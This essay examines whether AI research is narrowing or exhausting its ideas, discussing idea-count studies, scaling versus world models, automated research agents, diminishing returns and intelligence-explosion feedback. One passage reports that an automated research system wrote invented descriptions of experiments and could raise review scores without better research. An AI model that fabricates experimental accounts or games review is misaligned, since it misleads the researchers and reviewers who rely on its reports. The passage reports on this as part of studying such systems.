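The claim that breakthroughs exhaust themselves depends on a different measure, in which every noun counts as an idea. A noun is stable in a year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is new when it first becomes stable and dead after three years without being stable, though it can revive. The number of active ideas is the number of nouns that have ever been stable, minus the number currently dead.

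The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and fell back each time. For the number of active ideas, Lu and colleagues fitted an S-curve separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 and after 2017:

active ideas = n₀ + K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *n*₀ is the number inherited from the previous period, *K* is how many the new period can add, *r* is the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the year when growth is fastest. The ceiling is *n*₀ + *K*, which they call the field's carrying capacity, a term from ecology. They also let the curve decline by a constant percentage each year from a certain year. For example, with a ceiling of 15,000 ideas and a decline of 2 per cent a year, about 14,100 would remain after three years.

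Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and steeply after the transformer. Since 2022 the number has begun to bend downwards again before reaching a new ceiling. Lu and colleagues say this last period is too short for a firm conclusion.

They found a similar rise and fall in structural biology after two breakthroughs, cryo-electron microscopy (a way of imaging frozen molecules) and AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins). The microscopy came largely from academic laboratories, so it seems the pattern can occur even when companies don't set the research agenda. However, AlphaFold produced relatively few new ideas and mostly revived dormant ones, which suggests a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it.

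### Whether the count shows exhaustion

Nouns are a rough proxy for ideas. "Transformer" and "attention" were both common words before 2017, so a count of new nouns may have missed the most important new idea of that year. A new combination of existing techniques need not add a noun either, although Lu and colleagues believe recombination is the process under threat. They answer part of this objection by repeating the analysis with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns, which gave the same pattern. Phrases can record some combinations, but counting them still measures vocabulary.

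The curve's good fit to the years 2012 to 2017 is also weak evidence that a ceiling existed. The curve has six adjustable numbers and the period has only six annual values, so it could pass close to almost any six points. The claim that exhaustion gets worse with each breakthrough therefore depends mainly on comparing two short periods.

The figures for the latest years are the least reliable. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers use it in 2025, but Lu and colleagues took their data from a December 2025 copy of OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, which probably lacked some of that year's papers. For 2025 itself, they had no following year to check. Both problems could lower the count for the last years, where the newest decline appears.

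Missing abstracts could also distort the results, because Lu and colleagues used only papers that had them. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) found that 45.5 per cent of works in a 2024 version of the database had no English abstract. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, several large publishers, including IEEE, a major publisher of computer science, supplied no abstracts to a central registry in 2023 and 2024. If coverage changed over the years, the mix of topics in the sample could shift even if researchers' interests did not. Lu and colleagues' checks do not address this possibility.

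Public papers also leave out much of what companies do. The available evidence suggests that this unpublished work is no more varied than the published work. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), an analysis of AI preprints, found that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research. It also found that the diversity of AI research as a whole had stagnated, so the concern is older than the current language models.

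Lu and colleagues also did not measure what AI systems can do. Research attention was highly concentrated in 2024 and 2025, yet the highest ECI score rose faster in those years than before. Concentrating on one method may be efficient while it still produces gains. Lu and colleagues accept that this can be true, but say their claim is about what remains for the next method to build on. They have not tested that claim, because they do not show that a narrower field takes longer to produce its next breakthrough. Their data are good evidence that attention has narrowed since 2017, but much weaker evidence that AI is running out of ideas.

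### Who is betting on something else

Some well-known researchers are already working on alternatives. One is Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he told Patel that new research ideas drove AI from 2012 until about 2020, when scaling took over, and that the field is now returning to research. He thinks models need to learn more efficiently, as people do. He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that something important will still be missing, according to The Decoder.

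Sutskever also said that he could not talk freely about his ideas. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has still not disclosed its architecture, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. Secret research widens the search, although a study of published papers would miss it. It helps the field less than published research does, because other researchers cannot build on ideas they don't know about.

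Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A JEPA model compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary rather than every word or pixel. In a video of a windy street, it could predict where a car will go without predicting how each leaf will move.

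An agent could use a world model to compare the likely results of several actions before trying any of them, so it would need less trial and error. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before. That is encouraging, but the task is narrow, and world models still work mainly over short periods. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), recent papers from LeCun's circle show that models of this type remain brittle.

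In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that an undiscovered architecture will bring as large a gain as the transformer brought over LSTMs. Marcus treats this as a concession. Altman's bet is also compatible with scaling, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs seems to have grown with training compute. A successor of the same kind would be most valuable to companies that kept increasing their computing power.

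Investors have put billions of dollars into new research companies, often called neolabs, but the total depends on the definition. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 companies founded over two years that raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 per cent had released a commercial product. Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026) reports a much wider count by the investment firm Leonis Capital of 119 companies and $94.3 billion since 2024.

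Safe Superintelligence has raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion. World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional spaces, had raised $1.23 billion by February, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. The chipmaker AMD has since agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion. Odyssey, another world-model company, raised $310 million, according to Dotson's (2026) *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes, which aims to train models with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion.

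These sums are small compared with spending on scaling. The Economist's total of $23 billion comes to about $11.5 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of what the industry now spends annually on AI chips and data centres. Still, the total is more than four times OpenAI's estimated spending on research computing in 2024. People who want to try another approach have far more money than was available to the few who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s.

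However, a large number of companies does not guarantee a variety of approaches. Several of the best-funded companies are building world models, as are Google DeepMind and Nvidia. UA.News' *TypeSafe AI raises $870 mln at $7.5 bln valuation* describes a model that outputs probabilities instead of text but still uses the transformer. Discovery Loop, which raised $1.2 billion according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), is trying to automate research rather than develop a particular alternative to language models.

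### The case for staying with scaling

The best-known historical argument for scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it eventually perform better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that relied on experts' understanding of the game.

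If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, it will be about seven times as great after five years. A clever method that cannot use the extra power may be obsolete by the time it works. But the lesson depends on computing power continuing to get cheaper, so it would be a less reliable guide if prices fell more slowly.

Sutton's argument also favours general methods over handmade ones, but it does not favour language models in particular. In his notes on the essay, Nielsen identifies the winning methods as mainly search and learning. LeCun's world models also learn from data, so the argument does not count against them. The argument applies more strongly against systems that depend on rules written by people. The transformer was a new idea that used computing power better than its predecessor, so Sutton's argument gives researchers a reason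 to look for another such idea.

Companies may still prefer to improve what they have. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a new method that makes training ten times as efficient is worth about one year of ordinary progress. A company that expects to need five years to develop it has little reason to start. If spending on computing power stopped rising and effective compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, the same method would be worth almost three years of progress. A slowdown would therefore make alternatives more attractive, and some researchers would switch to them without any special effort to protect variety.

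But that switch could come late, because a new method can take decades to develop and a stall can end its funding, as happened in past AI winters. This is a good reason to support several approaches while scaling still works.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks scaling is already becoming less effective. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain, and cites small models that outperform much larger, older ones. These comparisons show that size alone is a poor guide to capability, but they are mostly evidence of catch-up progress and do not show that the leading models would gain nothing from more compute.

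Her earlier essay, *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), raises a more serious difficulty for Sutton's reading of history. Hooker argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks did not succeed until researchers could run them on GPUs. Capsule networks, a later design for recognising images, relied on operations that GPUs and similar chips performed poorly. Which methods won therefore depended partly on which chips researchers had.

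Chips have since become more specialised. By Dally's estimates, a method that could use neither the simpler number formats nor the more complex instructions of recent Nvidia chips would have a peak speed about 200 times lower. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that Li, the company's co-founder, explained the sale by writing that World Labs needed to get "closer to the hardware" to avoid being held back in efficiency. Most competing approaches have no chipmaker adapting its designs to them, so a better idea could perform worse in early tests on today's chips and never attract the money to build chips that suit it.

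## Whether AI systems can widen the search

Researchers choose popular methods partly because they can lose years of their careers on an unpopular one. AI systems have no careers, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies at once, so it could assign some to methods that few people would risk their time on. It could also use them for more of the work its staff already do. Whether automation widens the search or only speeds it up depends on which parts of research AI systems do well.

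AI research has four main steps: proposing an idea, implementing it in code, testing it and choosing what to pursue next. Speeding up only one step has a limited effect because the others still take as long as before. Suppose an idea takes ten days, five of them for implementation. If AI systems make implementation ten times as fast and change nothing else, the idea still takes 5.5 days, so research goes less than twice as fast.

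### What current systems do at each step

AI systems already write good proposals. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study involving more than 100 language-processing researchers, in which AI-generated ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system trained to write research proposals and reports a gain in novelty of 8.4 per cent measured against all literature and 48 per cent against papers in the same field. The larger figure suggests that training can push a system away from its field's usual approaches, which could ease crowding. In a blind comparison based on 50 randomly chosen papers, human judges preferred the system's proposals to those of every rival but one by a statistically significant margin.

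These judges read only proposals, so they did not see whether the ideas worked. *CodeScientist* (2025) ran the experiments. Many of its system's early ideas were near-duplicates, used the wrong measure or were very hard to implement, so the developers picked 50 workable ones by hand. Those 50 led to six discoveries that experts validated, though outside reviewers judged all six incremental at best. Six out of 50 is a good yield, but it does not show how well the system would do without people choosing among its ideas.

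Implementation has improved quickly. Several earlier systems could edit only single-file programs. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build a system that can change programs spanning many files. It starts from one published paper and its code, looks for the paper's limitations and tries to improve on it. The system produced new papers that build on three published ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra made four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

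How much AI helps with testing depends on how easily people can check a result. Checking whether a program runs faster takes minutes, but checking whether a new network design works better at large scale may require an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up the optimisation of existing systems more than the search for new architectures. Laboratories' own tests fit this expectation so far. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

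This is a problem for the argument that AI systems will end a plateau. The transformer was a new architecture whose advantage grew with scale. If the next large advance is similar, it will be the kind that automated research currently does least to help find.

Tests also have to be reliable and reported truthfully. Miyai and colleagues found it hard to detect invented descriptions of experiments in the papers their system wrote, and they warn that such systems can raise their review scores without doing better research. Their system tries up to 50 rounds of changes to a method and stops when one beats the original. Such a search will sometimes accept a change that scored higher only by chance.

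Most of the evidence on how well AI systems choose what to pursue comes from the laboratories that build them. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. Models released in 2025 did better than people 50 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is an improvement by the company's own measure, but a good choice within a current project is easier to recognise than a good choice of research field, whose value may take years to become clear.

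### How 21 of about 5,000 ideas succeeded

Miyai and colleagues cite a much-repeated figure for the success rate of automated research: only 21 of about 5,000 AI-generated ideas worked. The figure comes from *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which a system searched for better methods in three areas of AI for about a month. The areas were finding which agent caused a group of AI agents to fail, making language models produce text faster, and detecting text written by AI.

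In each area, the system started from a strong published method and proposed ways around its limitations. A language model scored every idea from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and how informative a test would be. The system sent the idea with the highest weighted sum of scores to a coding agent, which implemented and tested it. It stored the results in a shared memory and used them to inform later proposals. If an idea beat the published method, other agents ran more experiments and wrote a paper.

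| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas generated | About 5,000 | |
| Ideas tested | About 1,100 | 22% |
| Ideas that brought progress | 21 | 1.9% |

The system never tested about 3,900 of the 5,000 ideas, so 21 in 5,000 is not a success rate. Experts examined 300 of the failed tests and found that about 60 per cent had ended early because of implementation errors. If that proportion held for all the failures, only about 450 ideas had a proper test, and nearly 5 per cent of those succeeded. Weng and colleagues used models from 2025, and better coding agents should waste fewer tests.

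Choosing what to test probably mattered too. When Weng and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen ideas in each of the three areas, almost none worked. If random ideas had succeeded as often as the selected ones, about six of the 300 would have worked.

The gains varied widely. Accuracy at identifying the agent at fault rose from 16.7 to 47.5 per cent in one version of the test, while text generation sped up by only 1.9 per cent. Three human reviewers gave the system's five papers an average rating of 5.00, close to the average of 5.08 for all submissions to a leading conference in 2025. None of the 21 ideas was comparable to the transformer.

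In a one-week trial, the system made one advance with four GPUs and 11 advances with 16 GPUs. Weng and colleagues describe the relationship between computing power and advances as nearly linear, and suggest that sharing findings between parallel searches helped. The trend is uncertain because there were so few advances, and a week is too short to show whether the system would run out of ideas.

The low success rate was workable because each test took little computing time. The search used a little over 20,000 GPU-hours, or about 18 for each idea tested and 1,000 for each success. If every test had needed a training run of 10,000 GPU-hours, each success would have taken more than 500,000 at the same rate. Weng and colleagues conclude that this kind of mass trial and error is impractical for training large models, where people still have to supply the ideas.

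Miyai and colleagues needed only about ten ideas per starting paper to find one that worked. Their system could keep revising an idea until it beat the original, so the two rates aren't comparable. Both rates depend heavily on how many attempts each idea gets and what counts as success.

### Why automated search runs into diminishing returns

Tests that need few resources let a laboratory go through easy ideas quickly, and then it has to look for hard ones. Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe this with an apple-picking model, in which ideas are apples at different heights. An AI agent quickly picks those within its reach, and further searching then yields very little.

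Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements and an agent can find 30 of them. If each $1,000 of searching finds half of the reachable improvements that remain, the agent finds 15 with the first $1,000, about seven with the second and fewer than one with the fifth. Spending another million dollars would not enable the agent to find the other 70, though a more capable model might find them.

METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Its July 2026 study, which Cunningham led, introduced the expenditure horizon, the spending level at which people and AI agents achieve the same speed-up. Agents give better value than people only below that level. The researchers estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up.

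If an agent reached a 2 per cent speed-up for $1,000, and the same speed-up would cost $5,000 in human work, the agent would have done the job for a fifth of the price. But if it then found nothing more, anyone willing to spend more than $5,000 would get a larger speed-up by hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent in METR's study found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

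This evidence comes from one task, and the agent's curve from a single run. The human estimate also assumes that each further 1 per cent is equally hard to achieve, although people eventually run out of easy improvements too. The result is still a reason not to treat agents as extra researchers who can be added without limit.

In this model, a new method makes further easy improvements possible, and agents could find those within weeks. AI systems might therefore make progress faster after a plateau, even if people have to find the methods that end it. They would also use up each method's easy improvements sooner, so the next plateau could arrive earlier.

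Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on what it has kept. They assume that some discoveries turn up much more often than others. If the *k*th easiest discovery turns up with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, where *a* is greater than 1, then

cost of *D* different discoveries ∝ *D*^*a*

Further discoveries take more effort because the system mostly repeats easy discoveries between rare ones. The effort needed for one more discovery grows as *D*^(*a* − 1), so its growth depends strongly on *a*.

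| | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more discovery, after a million rather than a thousand | 4 times as high | 1,000 times as high |
| Growth in total spending needed to double the number of discoveries | 2.3 times | 4 times |

Both values of *a* are illustrative, and nobody has measured the exponent for AI research. NOVA also counts all discoveries equally, so progress need not slow when discoveries become less frequent if the later ones are more valuable.

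NOVA is more directly relevant to the variety of ideas. A system that retrains on its accepted results becomes more likely to produce similar ones each time. Suppose every round makes accepted ideas 1.5 times as likely relative to an untried alternative. After 20 rounds, an alternative that began equally likely is about 3,300 times less likely, and the system may never try it. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round prevents this by making old advantages fade. Ideas that neither the system nor the starting distribution would ever generate still require new combinations, deliberate exploration or help from people.

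Mistakes in checking become more serious as discoveries get rarer. Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates, and its checker accepts every good one and 1 per cent of the bad ones. If 100 are good, it accepts about 100 good and 100 bad. If later only ten are good, it still accepts about 100 bad ones, so more than nine in ten of the accepted results are false, and the system retrains on all the results it accepted. Mathematics is unusually suitable for this kind of automation because computers can check formal proofs almost perfectly, while experiments in AI are much noisier.

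### When AI progress could sustain itself

AI systems could escape diminishing returns if every improvement made them enough better at research to find the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to speed up with no further growth in staff or computing power. The condition is

return to research × research gain per ECI point × capability elasticity > 1

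The estimated return to research is about 1. The estimated capability elasticity, which measures how much the ECI rises as algorithms improve, is 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI (6.5 × ln 2).

With these values, the research gain per ECI point has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for progress to accelerate. Gaining one point takes roughly 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, and at a return of 1, maintaining the pace after that gain takes 15 per cent more research effort. If the better model supplies that extra effort, progress can continue at the same rate without more people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive to maintain the pace.

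Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, for each point.

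Feedback below the threshold would still help during a plateau. Suppose staff and computing power stopped growing for ten years and the gain stayed at 9 per cent per point. Under the idea production function, with λ and β at 1, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 56-fold, compared with 12-fold without AI's help. This would still be far below its old trend of tripling every year. The feedback raises the return to AI research from 1 to about 2.3. Matching the return of 5 in chips would require a gain of about 12 per cent per point.

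However, both sides of the comparison are uncertain. The 15 per cent threshold depends on the return to research, and published figures imply values from about 0.7 to 2. The threshold also assumes that better algorithms raise the ECI exactly as more training compute does, which may be wrong if the algorithms' benefit depends on scale.

| Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | | Reported uplift over 16 points | Gain per ECI point |
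|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22% | | 1.4× | 2% |
| 1 | 15% | | 2× | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | | 4× | 9% |

With a return of 2, a fourfold uplift would already be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from engineers judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if engineers worked four times as fast, research would speed up by less than that, because experiments still take time and computing power.

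The gain per point is probably rising. GPT-1 and GPT-2 were of little use in research, so moving from one to the other helped researchers far less than moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An average over 16 points does not show such a change. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold uplift, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The gain could fall again if AI agents run short of experimental compute or of tasks they can do.

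Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that passing the threshold would make AI capability shoot up without limit only if the time for each trip round the feedback loop also shrank rapidly towards zero. If successive generations of AI took 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on, infinitely many would fit into two years. If training and testing always took at least three months, at most eight would, though progress could still be faster than exponential.

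### Whether progress has already sped up

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam makes the strongest recent case against self-sustaining progress. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Their calculation gives Naam's range only if the uplift over the 16 points is about 1.3 to 1.6 times, which is well below what Anthropic's engineers reported but close to the lower answers in METR's survey.

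Naam also argues that AI progress has not sped up, even though developers use AI far more than they used to. He cites data from OpenAI as further evidence that the feedback is weak. Noah Smith, who published the post on his blog, writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that Naam takes these data to suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Ideas are getting harder to find, so developers may need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

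If AI's contribution is offsetting the growing difficulty of research, AI could be doing a great deal of useful work even though the trend is steady, and progress would have slowed without it. A steady trend therefore strongly suggests that feedback from AI into AI research has not yet caused runaway progress, but it is poor evidence that the feedback is weak. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

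The laboratories' measures mostly show more activity. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the amount of research behind each line varies, and AI-written programs may simply be longer. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for AI coding shows that the company values these assistants highly, but compute is an input to research and doesn't measure its results.

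A METR report on research inside Anthropic is the most direct reply to Naam. In the passage Smith quotes, METR says it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Outsiders can't check the acceleration or the 80 per cent estimate, because METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal capability index, not the public ECI, and relied on data that Anthropic has not released. The public ECI provides some support. Its records of November 2026, set after Naam wrote, were several months ahead of trend, but a few records are not enough to establish a faster trend.

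Patel answers the sceptics by comparing AI research to mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later, by his account, one solved a famous open problem in 88 hours. He expects similar progress in AI research, where persistence can also uncover many easy gains. The comparison works best for problems whose solutions can be checked easily and reliably, which is often not true of new architectures.

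Forecasts have moved sharply since METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks many people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, but that some now wrongly treat the fastest outcome as the expected one. Small changes in the estimated acceleration can move forecast dates by years.

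The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but doubt that it will run away. According to Smith, they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and they infer from an economic model that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, AI systems have made the search for ideas faster but not cheaper, and it would still slow down if spending stopped growing.
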